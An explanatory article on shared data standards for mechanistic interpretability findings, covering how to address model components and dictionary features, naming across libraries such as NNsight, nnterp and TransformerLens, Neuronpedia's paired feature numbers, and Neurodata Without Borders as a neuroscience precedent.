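# Shared data standards for findings about the internals of AI models

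## What counts as a finding about model internals, and what a data standard is made of

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A finding in this field is a claim about what some part of a model represents or does, together with the data that support it. For example, a finding might be that a certain direction in a model's internal state represents the colour blue, or that a few parts of the model work together to complete a repeated phrase.

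A data standard is an agreed way of recording results so that people and programs not involved in the original work can read, compare and check them. Biologists have had such standards for more than twenty years. At the end of 2026, interpretability has no general standard, and its results are mostly in papers, blog posts and tool-specific files. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) sketched the possible layers of a standard and expected it to develop slowly, as the field comes to agree on what a good experiment looks like.

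### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. In between, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector begins as an embedding, which depends on the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken this running total, the residual stream, to a shared memory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

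$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.)

Several attention heads produce the attention term by carrying information from one position to another. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, one kind of head copies information from "Sally" to the later position, which raises the logit for "Sally". The other term comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. The MLP's inner units are called neurons. Heads, neurons and whole layers are components, meaning parts that the architecture defines. An activation is the number or vector that a part produces while the model processes an input.

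### From neurons to features and circuits

Most neurons in a model are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several things that seem unrelated. Studying a model neuron by neuron, as early researchers tried to do, therefore works badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads, and evidence that some representations spread over several layers. Researchers look instead for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they treat as representing one property of the input.

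A dictionary is a set of features that an auxiliary network learns from a model's activations. The sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of auxiliary network, encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ with nearly all entries at zero, then rebuilds $h$ from $z$ with a decoder $D$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The standard version is trained to minimise $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to $h$, and the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. A transcoder is similarly sparse but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label, which is a short description of what the feature is thought to respond to.

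A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher chooses the property first, such as the grammatical number of a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those activations, though the model may not use it.

Researchers test whether a model uses a part or feature by changing the model's activations. In an ablation, they remove or replace the activation of a part and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations, or strengthen it, and see whether the output changes as expected from the feature's label.

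A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. An attribution graph is narrower. It covers a single prompt, and its link weights are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Sharkey and colleagues describe research on model internals as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. A finding that others can use includes something from each step: a part of the model, a statement of what that part does, and a test of that statement.

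### Checking one finding

Barez and colleagues give a typical example, a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Manipulating the neuron moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. In an invented version of this example that uses a feature instead of a neuron, a research group reports that feature 4,127 of its dictionary for layer 12 responds to the word "blue" and pushes the model towards naming blue objects. What would someone outside the group need to check this?

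Their formula for the effect of an intervention gives a surprisingly complete answer:

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

The score $s$ is the measurement from running the model on an input, minus the measurement from running it again on that input with the activation of one part replaced. If feature 4,127 does push towards blue, ablating it should lower the measurement, so $s$ should be positive. To compute $s$, the stranger needs everything represented by the symbols on the right side of the equation.

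The name of a model family does not fully specify the model $f_\theta$. In Lan and colleagues' audit procedure, auditors fix the checkpoint (the exact saved weights), tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation set before testing. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matters even for a simple word, because many tokenizers treat "blue" at the start of a text and "blue" after a space as different tokens.

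The part is $S$. "Layer 12" is ambiguous unless the point within the layer is also specified. Software does not help much, because most open models circulate through the Hugging Face Transformers library, where each architecture has its own naming conventions and internal structure, as *nnterp* (2025) points out. The feature number 4,127 is even more ambiguous. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random seeds can learn different features, so the number identifies a feature only within a particular autoencoder's dictionary.

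The inputs are $x$. The passages on which a feature is most active are poor evidence by themselves because of feature absorption, a fault in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling goes wrong, notes that tests of one feature at a time miss this problem. The stranger therefore needs a broad sample of text, including passages that contain "blue" but do not activate the feature.

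$M$ is the measurement, and the choice of measurement can determine the result. Lan and colleagues imagine a hospital model that flags urgent cases, and a study that locates the responsible components by their effect on the probability of the word "urgent". When auditors instead measure the difference between the logits for urgent and non-urgent, several of those components have a negligible or negative effect. This can happen because the probability of one token depends on the logits of all the others, so the probability of "urgent" can rise even when the difference between the urgent and non-urgent logits stays the same.

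The last item to specify is the replacement value, $\tilde h_S$. Researchers use zero, an average over many texts, or the activation from a different prompt, and these choices can give different effects. The stranger also needs a comparison, such as the effect of ablating random parts of the same size, because a small effect is hard to interpret without one. A plausible label can't replace this comparison, since automated labelling can produce sensible-looking features even from a model with random weights.

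These needs fall into separate layers of a standard. The entries for the blue feature are illustrations.

| What has to be settled | For the blue feature | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects the claim is about | checkpoint, point in layer 12, dictionary version, feature 4,127, text sample | Identifiers |
| How the data are laid out | one activation per token, with required fields and their types | File format and schema |
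| What the words mean | defined terms for "colour word", "ablation to the average", "logit difference" | Controlled vocabulary |
| Why anyone should believe it | test, settings, effect size, comparison, code version | Evidence record |
| Whether the same thing exists elsewhere | a mapping to a counterpart in another dictionary or model | Reference frame |

A schema specifies, in a form a machine can check, which fields a record has, what type each one is, and which are required. A reference frame is a shared system of positions into which results from different individuals or models can be mapped. The stranger could check feature 4,127 without a reference frame. It is needed when a second group finds a blue feature in another model and somebody asks whether the two features are the same.

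The vocabulary layer matters because the field's most basic word, "feature", already has several meanings. In *DECODE*, a feature is any unit of a sparse autoencoder's encoding. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has causal bearing on it. Lan and colleagues, in a set of sample definitions for circuit research, define it as a component of the researcher's proposed high-level causal model, which makes it part of the explanation rather than the network. Feature 4,127 would meet the *DECODE* definition as soon as training ended, but would meet Barez and colleagues' definition only once the intervention had worked. Two databases could therefore use the column heading "feature" for different things.

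### Format, vocabulary and checklist

People often use "standard" for three different things. *BioSharing*, an account of an early registry of standards in the life sciences, distinguishes reporting guidelines, formats and terminologies. Reporting guidelines govern content (what authors must report), formats govern syntax (how the report is laid out in a file), and terminologies govern semantics (what the terms in the report mean).

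Standards for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, show how a checklist, its formats and a vocabulary can be separate. The checklist is MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment). *Machine actionable metadata models* (Batista, Gonzalez-Beltran and colleagues, 2022) describes how two large public databases implement it. GEO uses two formats, SOFT and MINiML. ArrayExpress used MAGE-ML and later replaced it with MAGE-TAB, and it takes its descriptive terms from a separate vocabulary, the Experimental Factor Ontology. Even for items as simple as a study's title and description, the four formats differed in what they called the field and whether they required it.

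Agreeing on a checklist does not make files interchangeable. Most checklists are prose for human readers, and a program cannot test a file against prose. Batista and colleagues rewrote several as schemas in JSON, a common text format for structured data, so that software can detect a missing field. But a schema cannot detect that a word has changed meaning. In a checklist for cell experiments, "library" means a collection of agents for disturbing cells. It means something quite different in a checklist for DNA and RNA sequencing, so a program that matched the two by name would merge unlike things. The word "feature" would cause the same problem in interpretability, where it also has more than one meaning.

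Sansone, McQuilton and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRsharing as a community approach to standards, repositories and policies*, add identifier schemes as a fourth kind of standard, alongside checklists, vocabularies and formats. Their registry, which grew out of BioSharing, has no separate class for evidence records or reference frames. Its usage figures suggest that the three familiar kinds are used in rather different settings. Journal policies recommended checklists 17 times as often as vocabularies and 12 times as often as formats. A group of 13 such policies recommended 33 standards, but no database implemented 11 of them, and ten of those 11 were checklists. By contrast, 253 databases implemented FASTA, a plain format for genetic sequences, which none of the journal policies mentioned. Somebody has to build a format before data can be exchanged, whereas recommending a checklist takes an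 editor almost no effort.

Three older standards are the main precedents for the layers in the table. The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for what genes and their products do. Neurodata Without Borders is a file format for recordings of brain activity and the experiments that produced them. The Allen atlases are maps of the mouse and human brain that let researchers place measurements from different individuals in a common frame.

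### What interpretability has instead

Recent surveys agree that the field lacks shared ways to evaluate findings. Barez and colleagues describe incompatible metrics for methods that can all be used to steer a model. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering by how far behaviour changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics for faithfulness (how well an explanation reproduces what the full model does), completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), writing from a statistical perspective, finds no consensus on how to tell whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general, and adds that many findings rest on small sets of examples.

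MIB, a shared benchmark, ranks methods for locating circuits and causal variables by scoring them on common tasks, and SAEBench does something similar for sparse autoencoders. These rankings are little help to a researcher who wants to look up what others have established about one part of one model.

Lan and colleagues open with an example of this problem, in which two peer-reviewed studies of the same mechanism in a neural network reached contradictory conclusions. It took a third paper to show that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable. Structured records would not have settled who was right, but they might have shown sooner that the two groups had run different tests.

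### Who would exchange the records

Researchers are the most obvious users, and some already share a limited kind of record. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. It also announced a public site, Neuronpedia, where people can annotate and share the graphs and test them by changing feature values. Beyond this, researchers mostly want the convenience of searching results across studies, reusing a feature without relearning its dictionary, and finding negative results that never became papers.

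AI companies have models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They would want records that remain usable from one model version to the next and that let them support a claim without sharing the weights.

Outside auditors have become a more concrete audience during 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, with public reports. An auditor who examines model internals needs a claim precise enough to be shown false, and enough of the data and settings to recompute the number that supports it.

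Automated research agents need the same things in a stricter form, because they cannot ask a paper's authors what they meant. Lan and colleagues argue that if every result followed one schema, software could compare findings at a scale no human team could manage. They also built a small tool that uses a language model to check a written account of a circuit for ten kinds of support. On a toy example, it found eight and reported that the account lacked tests with several random seeds and with alternative ways of breaking ties when pruning the circuit. Because the tool works from prose, it can establish only that an account mentions a test. An agent could rerun the test if a structured record included the activations, settings and metric.

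## Naming the model and the part a finding is about

Any record of the blue feature has to start with an address, so that a program can identify the model and the numbers inside it that the claim is about. "Layer 12, feature 4,127" is only part of an address. The table shows a complete address, with invented values, and the problem caused by leaving out each item.

| Item | For the blue feature | What goes wrong without it |
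|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | repository name, plus the commit that fixes the weights | the test runs on different weights |
| Weight processing | raw weights, as downloaded | the same point gives different numbers |
| Tokenizer | files from the same commit; start-of-text token added | "position 7" is a different word |
| Point in the computation | residual stream leaving layer 12, counting from 0 | the dictionary reads a vector it never saw in training |
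| Dictionary and version | repository, file and commit | 4,127 picks out an unrelated feature |
| Feature index | 4,127, counting from 0 | the record describes a whole dictionary |

Some of these faults stop a program with an error message, which does little harm. The worse ones return a plausible number.

### The model

GPT-2 small has at least three names in current use: `openai-community/gpt2` on Hugging Face, `gpt2` in a lot of existing research code, and GPT2-SMALL in Neuronpedia's database of features, which also lists Pythia-70M-Deduped as P70M-D. A lookup table can match the different names for each model. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and changing activations, is phasing out its short aliases in favour of the full Hugging Face names.

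Even a model's full name does not identify its exact weights. Hugging Face keeps each model in a version-controlled repository, and a program that loads a model by name alone gets the current version. Some repositories also hold many checkpoints from one model's training. EleutherAI published 154 for each Pythia model. Recording the commit, which identifies one saved state of a repository, specifies which weights the finding is about.

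### One part, several names

Hugging Face's names differ between models, starting with the list of layers, which is `transformer.h` in the code for GPT-2 and `model.layers` in the code for Llama. Interpretability libraries add their own names. All the names below refer to the residual stream as it leaves layer 5.

| Library | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
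| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | the same |
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | the same |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | the same |

NNsight keeps each model's original names for its parts. It wraps any model written in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, and lets researchers read or replace activations while the original code runs. The numbers therefore match those of the published model, but an address written for GPT-2 fails on Llama because the two models name their parts differently.

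An address can also break when Hugging Face changes its code. From version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. This caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, according to *nnterp*. Code that took the first item of a layer's output used to get the activations for every text in a batch, but after the change it got them for the first text only.

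The nnterp library is a thin wrapper around NNsight that renames the parts of a model. It has a list of substitutions for each architecture, such as `h` to `layers` and `attn` to `self_attn`, so every supported model has the same structure: token embeddings, numbered layers that each contain an attention module and an MLP, a final normalisation and an output head. The original names still work. The accessor `layers_output[5]` always returns a tensor, whatever the underlying code returns.

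nnterp runs tests whenever someone loads a model, because a renaming scheme is only useful if the new names point at the right modules. The tests check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping a layer preserves causality. They caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. The paper reports that nnterp covers more than 50 model variants, but gives the number of architecture families as 16 in the abstract and 21 in the main text. Its appendix lists 26 model classes, four with unfinished support for attention probabilities.

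nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* describes the tests' limits. For instance, a model may transform its attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them, and when the library has no test results for a user's versions of NNsight and Transformers, it can only issue a warning. The paper left access to queries, keys, values and the MLP's inner activations to future work, so the scheme it describes has no portable name for a single neuron.

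TransformerLens used to take the opposite approach to NNsight. Its developers rewrote every architecture inside one common implementation, which gave uniform names, but any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. The nnterp paper still describes the library this way. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced that the library now runs the original Hugging Face model and attaches uniform names through an adapter for each architecture. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

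The new version also changed the names. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, and the old name remains as an alias, which Larson lists as a candidate for removal in version 4.0. A record that uses either name should therefore include the library version. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two old quantities: the attention module's own output, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ in the earlier formula for a layer, and the residual stream after that output is added, $h'_\ell$. These are different vectors, so at least one of the two entries must be wrong.

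### The same name with different numbers

Two people can use the same checkpoint, library and activation name and still read different values. By default, older TransformerLens code changed a model's weights on loading. It folded the scale and bias of each normalisation step into the weights that follow, and subtracted the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. These changes make some analyses easier and preserve the model's ranking of next tokens, but they alter the intermediate activations. Version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode.

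For some methods, the result depends on whether the weights are raw or processed. Direct logit attribution, a common analysis, estimates how much each part of a model adds to a token's logit, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. A researcher who wants logits that match Hugging Face's, however, needs the raw weights. A dictionary trained on activations from one setting may also work badly on activations from the other. The address should therefore include the processing setting, even though it is easy to mistake for a software detail.

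A model's architecture can also change what a name refers to. In compatibility mode, `blocks.{i}.hook_attn_in` normally reads the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which normalise at a different place in the layer, it reads the residual stream after attention. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, so TransformerLens does not offer separate names for their inputs. A missing name is better than one whose meaning changes, because the program stops when it tries to use the missing name.

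### Murano's addresses

Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, proposed something closer to a written address. Murano is a framework, released in August 2026, for chaining interpretability operations into one experiment. It builds on nnterp and NNsight, and passes the identity of a component from one step to the next in a standard form such as

`L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1`

This means layer 5, the self-attention module, head 3, the query projection, at the last token position (−1). The layer and module are required, and the other fields are optional. Murano standardises the common names for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, but it stores any other module path as written, so those paths may work for only one architecture.

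The operations for ablating and patching (inserting an activation from another run) accept the addresses, but those for recording activations and steering take the layer and module as separate arguments. Only path patching uses the projection field. Makou and colleagues used the framework to reproduce selected results from two earlier studies, but did not test whether the addresses by themselves prevent mistakes.

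The address also has no field for the model, checkpoint or dictionary. In a case study, Makou and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B Instruct with feature 1466 of a dictionary at layer 20, and their code specified the model and dictionary in separate variables. This is sensible within one experiment, because the program has already loaded the model. A record shared with another laboratory also needs fields for the model, checkpoint and dictionary.

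The position field depends on the tokenizer and on padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length. If the padding comes at the end, position −1 in a short text is filler. In one of their reproductions, Makou and colleagues avoided this by computing the position of each prompt's last real token. Adding a start-of-text token also shifts every later position by one. The simplest protection is to store the token sequence itself. Neuronpedia's format for attribution graphs requires the prompt both as plain text and as a list of tokens.

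### Dictionaries and feature numbers

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* gives a feature's ID as `[MODEL_ID]@[SAE_ID]:[FEATURE_INDEX]`, the closest the field has to a complete public address. The SAE ID usually combines several facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia's *fall update* gives the source name `50-resid-post-gf`, which evidently stands for layer 50, the residual stream after that layer, and Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary.

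These short names don't always include a version. On Neuronpedia, `5-att-kk` stands for one dictionary for layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The underlying file's name is more than a hundred characters long, includes the learning rate and other training settings, and ends in "v9". Someone who finds feature 3118 of `5-att-kk` in a paper can't tell from the ID that it belongs to version 9, and has to trust that nobody has reused the short name for another version.

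Leaving out the dictionary altogether is worse. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B that work with its attribution-graph library, so "layer 8, feature 3829" could mean three different features. Its sample code gives the model's full name but uses only the alias "gemma" to load the transcoders.

Even the order of the numbers varies. The circuit-tracer library takes layer, position and then feature, so feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 is `(8, 3, 3829)`. In the graph files, the corresponding identifier would be `8_3829_3`. Named fields would prevent this confusion with almost no extra effort.

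### Paired numbers in attribution graphs

An attribution graph includes features from many layers, and each layer numbers its features from zero. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* deals with this by combining layer and index into a single number, using Cantor's pairing function:

$$\mathrm{cantor}(\ell, i) = \frac{(\ell+i)(\ell+i+1)}{2} + i.$$

The function numbers all pairs along diagonals. The fraction is the number of pairs whose sum is smaller than $\ell+i$, and the final $i$ is the position within the diagonal. Layer 2, feature 5 becomes $7 \times 8/2 + 5 = 33$. Layer 5, feature 2 lies on the same diagonal and becomes $28 + 2 = 30$.

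To decode a number $z$, find the diagonal and then the place on it:

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{\sqrt{8z+1}-1}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = z - \frac{s(s+1)}{2}, \qquad \ell = s - i.$$

For $z = 33$, $s$ is 7, so $i = 33 - 28 = 5$ and $\ell = 7 - 5 = 2$. The blue feature in layer 12 would have the number 8,571,857.

Graphs that use Neuronpedia's own feature pages must have the paired number in the `feature` field. Every whole number decodes to some layer and feature, so a plain index in that field never looks wrong. The sample node in Neuronpedia's schema contains this mistake. Its identifier and layer field place it at feature 253 of layer 0, but its `feature` field contains a plain 253, which decodes to feature 0 of layer 22. The correct paired number is 32,384. The schema requires only an integer or an empty value, so both numbers pass validation.

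A program can catch most such errors by decoding the number and comparing the result with the node's layer field. With 16,384 features in a layer, about one plain index in a hundred would match by chance, so it makes sense to check the whole graph.

Users may instead host the feature files themselves, but the instructions do not specify which number to use in the file names. They give two example names for the same folder, `781859.json` and `1234.json`. The first decodes to layer 15, feature 1234, so it looks like a paired number, while the second looks like the plain index of the same feature. Plain indices would cause collisions because a graph has one base address for all its feature files, so feature 1234 of layer 3 would need the same file name as feature 1234 of layer 15. Paired numbers are safer, but a reader of someone else's files still has to check which kind was used. The required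 contents of a feature file do not show this, since they include an index but no layer, model or dictionary.

The description of the `scan` field is "Indicates what the model and coders were used", where "coders" means the dictionaries. However, Neuronpedia uses the field only for a model ID, such as `gemma-2-2b`. The dictionary goes in other fields, all of them optional, so a graph can pass validation without recording which of Gemma's three transcoder sets it came from.

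### Hashes and persistent identifiers

A content hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. If one byte changes, the hash will almost certainly change, so anyone can use it to check that a downloaded dictionary is the one in the record. Software distributors routinely publish hashes. For example, the download page for version 1.3.0 of Dumas's nnterp gives a 64-character SHA-256 hash for each file.

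That release has two files, a source archive and an installable package, and their hashes are different. A dictionary saved in two formats would also have two different hashes. A hash identifies a file, so somebody still has to record that two files contain the same weights.

A persistent identifier, such as the DOI of a journal article, is a name that an organisation promises to keep working when the object moves. It is easier to cite than a hash and can lead to a page describing the object, its versions and its replacements. Someone has to maintain that page, including the entries for withdrawn objects, as the Gene Ontology does for its retired terms. Identifiers and hashes work best together, because readers can find the object with the identifier and then check it with the hash.

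Neither shows that the stranger's software is reading the right point in the model. A record could let the stranger check this by including a short token sequence and the activation the feature should have on it. A mismatch would reveal a wrong layer, different weight processing or a missing start-of-text token. Neuronpedia's graph files can already hold this information, since they must contain the prompt's tokens and may contain each node's activation.

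Retraining a dictionary is harder to deal with. The new file's hash correctly shows that it is a different object, but neither the hash nor the identifier connects feature 4,127 in the old dictionary to any feature in the new one. The old feature may have a close counterpart with a different number, several partial counterparts, or none. Somebody has to look for a match and record it as a finding with its own evidence. Until then, the old label applies only to the old dictionary, which is a good reason to keep the old file available.

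Users of a hosted model send text to a company's servers and never see the weights, so they can't compute a hash of them. The company may replace the model while keeping its name, and a finding about the earlier weights would then seem to apply to the new ones. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts can show that something has changed, but not what, and it might miss a small change. Only the company can supply a version identifier tied to the exact weights, and outsiders have to trust that it does so correctly.

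## File formats for recorded activity, in neuroscience and in language models

An address identifies a feature, but checking a claim about that feature also requires its activations, one for each token of some text, in a file that other people's software can read. Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem for their own recordings since 2014, and their solution is the Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) format. The nearest equivalent for language models, the INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF), first appeared in February 2026.

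Rübel, Tritt and colleagues point out in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (2022) that most recordings are tables of values by place and time, which computer scientists have known how to store efficiently for decades. The information a reader needs to interpret the table is harder to standardize, such as the species, the position of each electrode and what the animal was doing. Even members of one laboratory often record these facts in different ways.

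### The parts of NWB

NWB's developers split it into a specification language, a schema, a storage layer and programming interfaces so that they could change one part without rewriting the others.

The specification language describes what a file may contain in terms of groups, which work like folders; datasets, which are arrays of values; attributes, which attach small facts to a group or dataset; and links, which point to something elsewhere.

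The schema uses this notation to define types of neurophysiology data. `TimeSeries`, for instance, is the type for anything measured repeatedly over time. It has fields for the data, the unit of measurement and the times, which can be a list of timestamps or a start time with a sampling rate. `ElectricalSeries`, the type for voltages from electrodes in the brain, inherits these fields and adds a required reference to a table describing the electrodes. Software that can plot any `TimeSeries` can therefore plot the voltages, and a validator can reject a voltage recording that lacks the electrode reference.

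The storage layer translates groups and datasets into a file. NWB mainly uses HDF5, a general scientific format that can hold a tree of named arrays in one file. In 2022 the developers also had a prototype for Zarr, which splits arrays into many separate pieces and so suits cloud storage. *NeuroConv* (Mayorquin, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists both as supported.

HDF5 alone would not be a sufficient standard, because two laboratories could give the same array different names and units. Rübel and colleagues compare NWB with NIX, a format that offers a general model for annotated scientific data but leaves users to decide how to represent neurophysiology data. NIX files from different laboratories can therefore vary in structure and naming, which makes them harder to combine. Rübel and colleagues judge that more specific formats better meet the FAIR principles (that data should be findable,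 accessible, interoperable and reusable) but are more rigid.

Most scientists work with these layers only through PyNWB in Python or MatNWB in MATLAB, and each library can read files written by the other. MatNWB generates its code from the schema, so it is easy to update when the schema changes. PyNWB does the translation while it runs, which makes it easier to try new kinds of storage.

New experiments often produce data for which the schema has no type. A laboratory can write an extension in the same specification language, building on existing types, and list it in a public catalogue. One extension, which stores the output of simulated networks of neurons, defines a table of cells and their compartments, and a time series whose rows link to that table. The owners of an extension can propose it for the core schema. People have already tried the new type on real data by the time the proposal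 goes through NWB's technical team, a working group and a public review.

Much of this system would also work outside neuroscience. Rübel and colleagues moved the general parts, including the specification language, into a separate Python package called the Hierarchical Data Modeling Framework. They suggest that other biological fields use it to build their own formats, though the package does not require the data to be biological.

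### From a laboratory's files to the archive

A laboratory might record from a mouse with a Neuropixels probe, a silicon device that picks up hundreds of neurons at once, while a camera films the animal. The session would produce three sets of files. SpikeGLX, the recording program, writes the raw voltages. Spike-sorting software works out which voltage pulses came from the same neuron, and the laboratory keeps the results in the format of a program called Phy. DeepLabCut writes the positions of the body parts it tracks in the video.

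NeuroConv, an open-source Python library, can turn all three into a single NWB file. Its separate reader for each format extracts whatever metadata the files contain. A converter then merges the metadata into one structure that the researcher can edit, for example to add the experimenter's name and a description of the task. NWB requires the session's start time, so the researcher must supply it if the source files do not include it.

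The three systems also kept time separately. NeuroConv can align their recordings using pulses that one system sent to another, which corrects for different starting times and for clocks that drifted apart. It then writes the file piece by piece, so Mayorquin and colleagues have been able to convert files of more than 100 GB on computers with 8 GB of memory.

The last step is to upload the files to DANDI (Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration), a public archive that uses NWB as its main format. NeuroConv checks the required metadata and renames the files to fit the archive's conventions. DANDI groups them into a dataset, called a Dandiset, and takes its search information from the files where it can. The laboratory can keep adding recordings, but each released version is frozen and gets a DOI.

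A shared format lets people write tools that work on data from laboratories they have never contacted. DANDI Archive's *Introducing DANDI Atlas Explorer* (2026) announced a program that reads electrode positions from NWB files and draws them in a three-dimensional model of a mouse brain. A user can click a brain region to see every dataset with recordings from it. This works only because every NWB file stores the positions in the same place.

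The laboratory also has to decide how much to upload. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Allen Institute in Seattle shared its surveys of the mouse visual system. One Neuropixels session generates about 1.2 TB of raw data. The institute put spike times, stimuli, running speed and pupil tracking into NWB files, and uploaded the raw voltages separately for people who develop processing methods.

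Raw recordings are worth keeping because spike sorting involves a lot of interpretation. When researchers ran six sorting programs on the raw data from one session, more than 1,000 supposed neurons were each found by only one program, and at least five programs agreed on just 73. Comparison with simulated data suggested that most of the disputed neurons were false positives. Nobody could have discovered this from the spike times alone. Features raise a similar concern because they also come from an algorithm that someone chose, and nobody can try a different dictionary using only a file of feature activations.

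### Why version 1.0 did not last

According to Neurodata Without Borders' *About NWB*, the project began in mid-2014, when the Kavli Foundation brought together the Allen Institute, several well-known laboratories and the maintainers of an existing data archive. They released version 1.0 in 2015, after a year of development and testing on representative datasets.

Rübel and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a draft that was too narrow in scope and lacked dependable software, which made it "hard to use and unreliable in practice". They had a reason to be critical because they built its replacement, but one of them is Karel Svoboda, whose laboratory helped create 1.0. The group that created 1.0 had agreed on a format in a year but had not produced the tools that would make people want to use it.

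The second phase began in 2017 under software engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They separated the schema from the storage, wrote the Python and MATLAB libraries, and added the extension system. Version 2.0, a complete redesign, came out in early 2019 and left any laboratory that had adopted 1.0 with data in a superseded format.

Later changes caused trouble too, even though backward compatibility is one of NWB's stated design goals. The Allen Institute first released its Neuropixels files in October 2019, when NWB 2.0 was already out. It later updated the files to the newest version of the standard, and they stopped working with older versions of AllenSDK, the institute's software for downloading and reading data. De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had published papers using the institute's data, and common difficulties included format changes, slow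 downloads and unclear preprocessing. An archive can reduce the harm from format changes by keeping the old version of a file available when it adds a new one, as DANDI does with released datasets.

### How many people use it

The 2022 paper gives two figures for adoption: more than 53 laboratories and research organisations in its introduction, and more than 36 laboratories in its discussion. One of the paper's referees counted 71 datasets and 18 TB in the DANDI archive, which had grown to 138 datasets and 157 TB by the time the authors replied. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* (Gillon, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the archive's size as nearly a petabyte (1,000 TB) in mid-2025. A DANDI backup report for 24 December 2025 lists about 521,000 files, totalling 868 TB, in the part of the archive that holds ordinary NWB files. In April 2026 the DANDI search page showed 554 datasets.

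The number of datasets in DANDI has roughly quadrupled since the paper, though not all of them use NWB. The archive also accepts data that follow standards for brain imaging and microscopy, and its page in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration (DANDI)*, lists material from more than 20 species. Some of the growth is presumably due to funders' rules. The US National Institutes of Health requires the researchers it funds to share data, and depositing NWB files in DANDI is one way to comply.

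A deposit is also weak evidence of how a laboratory works from day to day. This was one of the main objections when the paper first went to the journal eLife, which publishes its reviews. The editors rejected it after the first round, commenting that it read more like "a press release or an advertisement" than a technical paper. The third referee suspected that many of the listed laboratories had contributed some test data but did not use NWB internally, and argued that changing formats is a heavy burden for an individual laboratory, while the benefits go mostly to other people. In other fields, scientists had adopted a format because it came with analysis software they wanted.

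Rübel and colleagues appealed, revised the paper and got it accepted. They removed a passage about prizes, compared NWB with other formats, added worked examples, and supplied the figures for DANDI. They answered the third referee by pointing to the analysis programs that could read NWB and to their training events, but did not show that laboratories used NWB for their own work. The first referee had asked what new biological insights had come from easier access to data, and how sharing had affected users' research. Rübel and colleagues replied that NWB's aims were to store diverse data in a unified way and to make data more FAIR. They gave examples of NWB doing so, but left open whether easier access had led to new biological insights.

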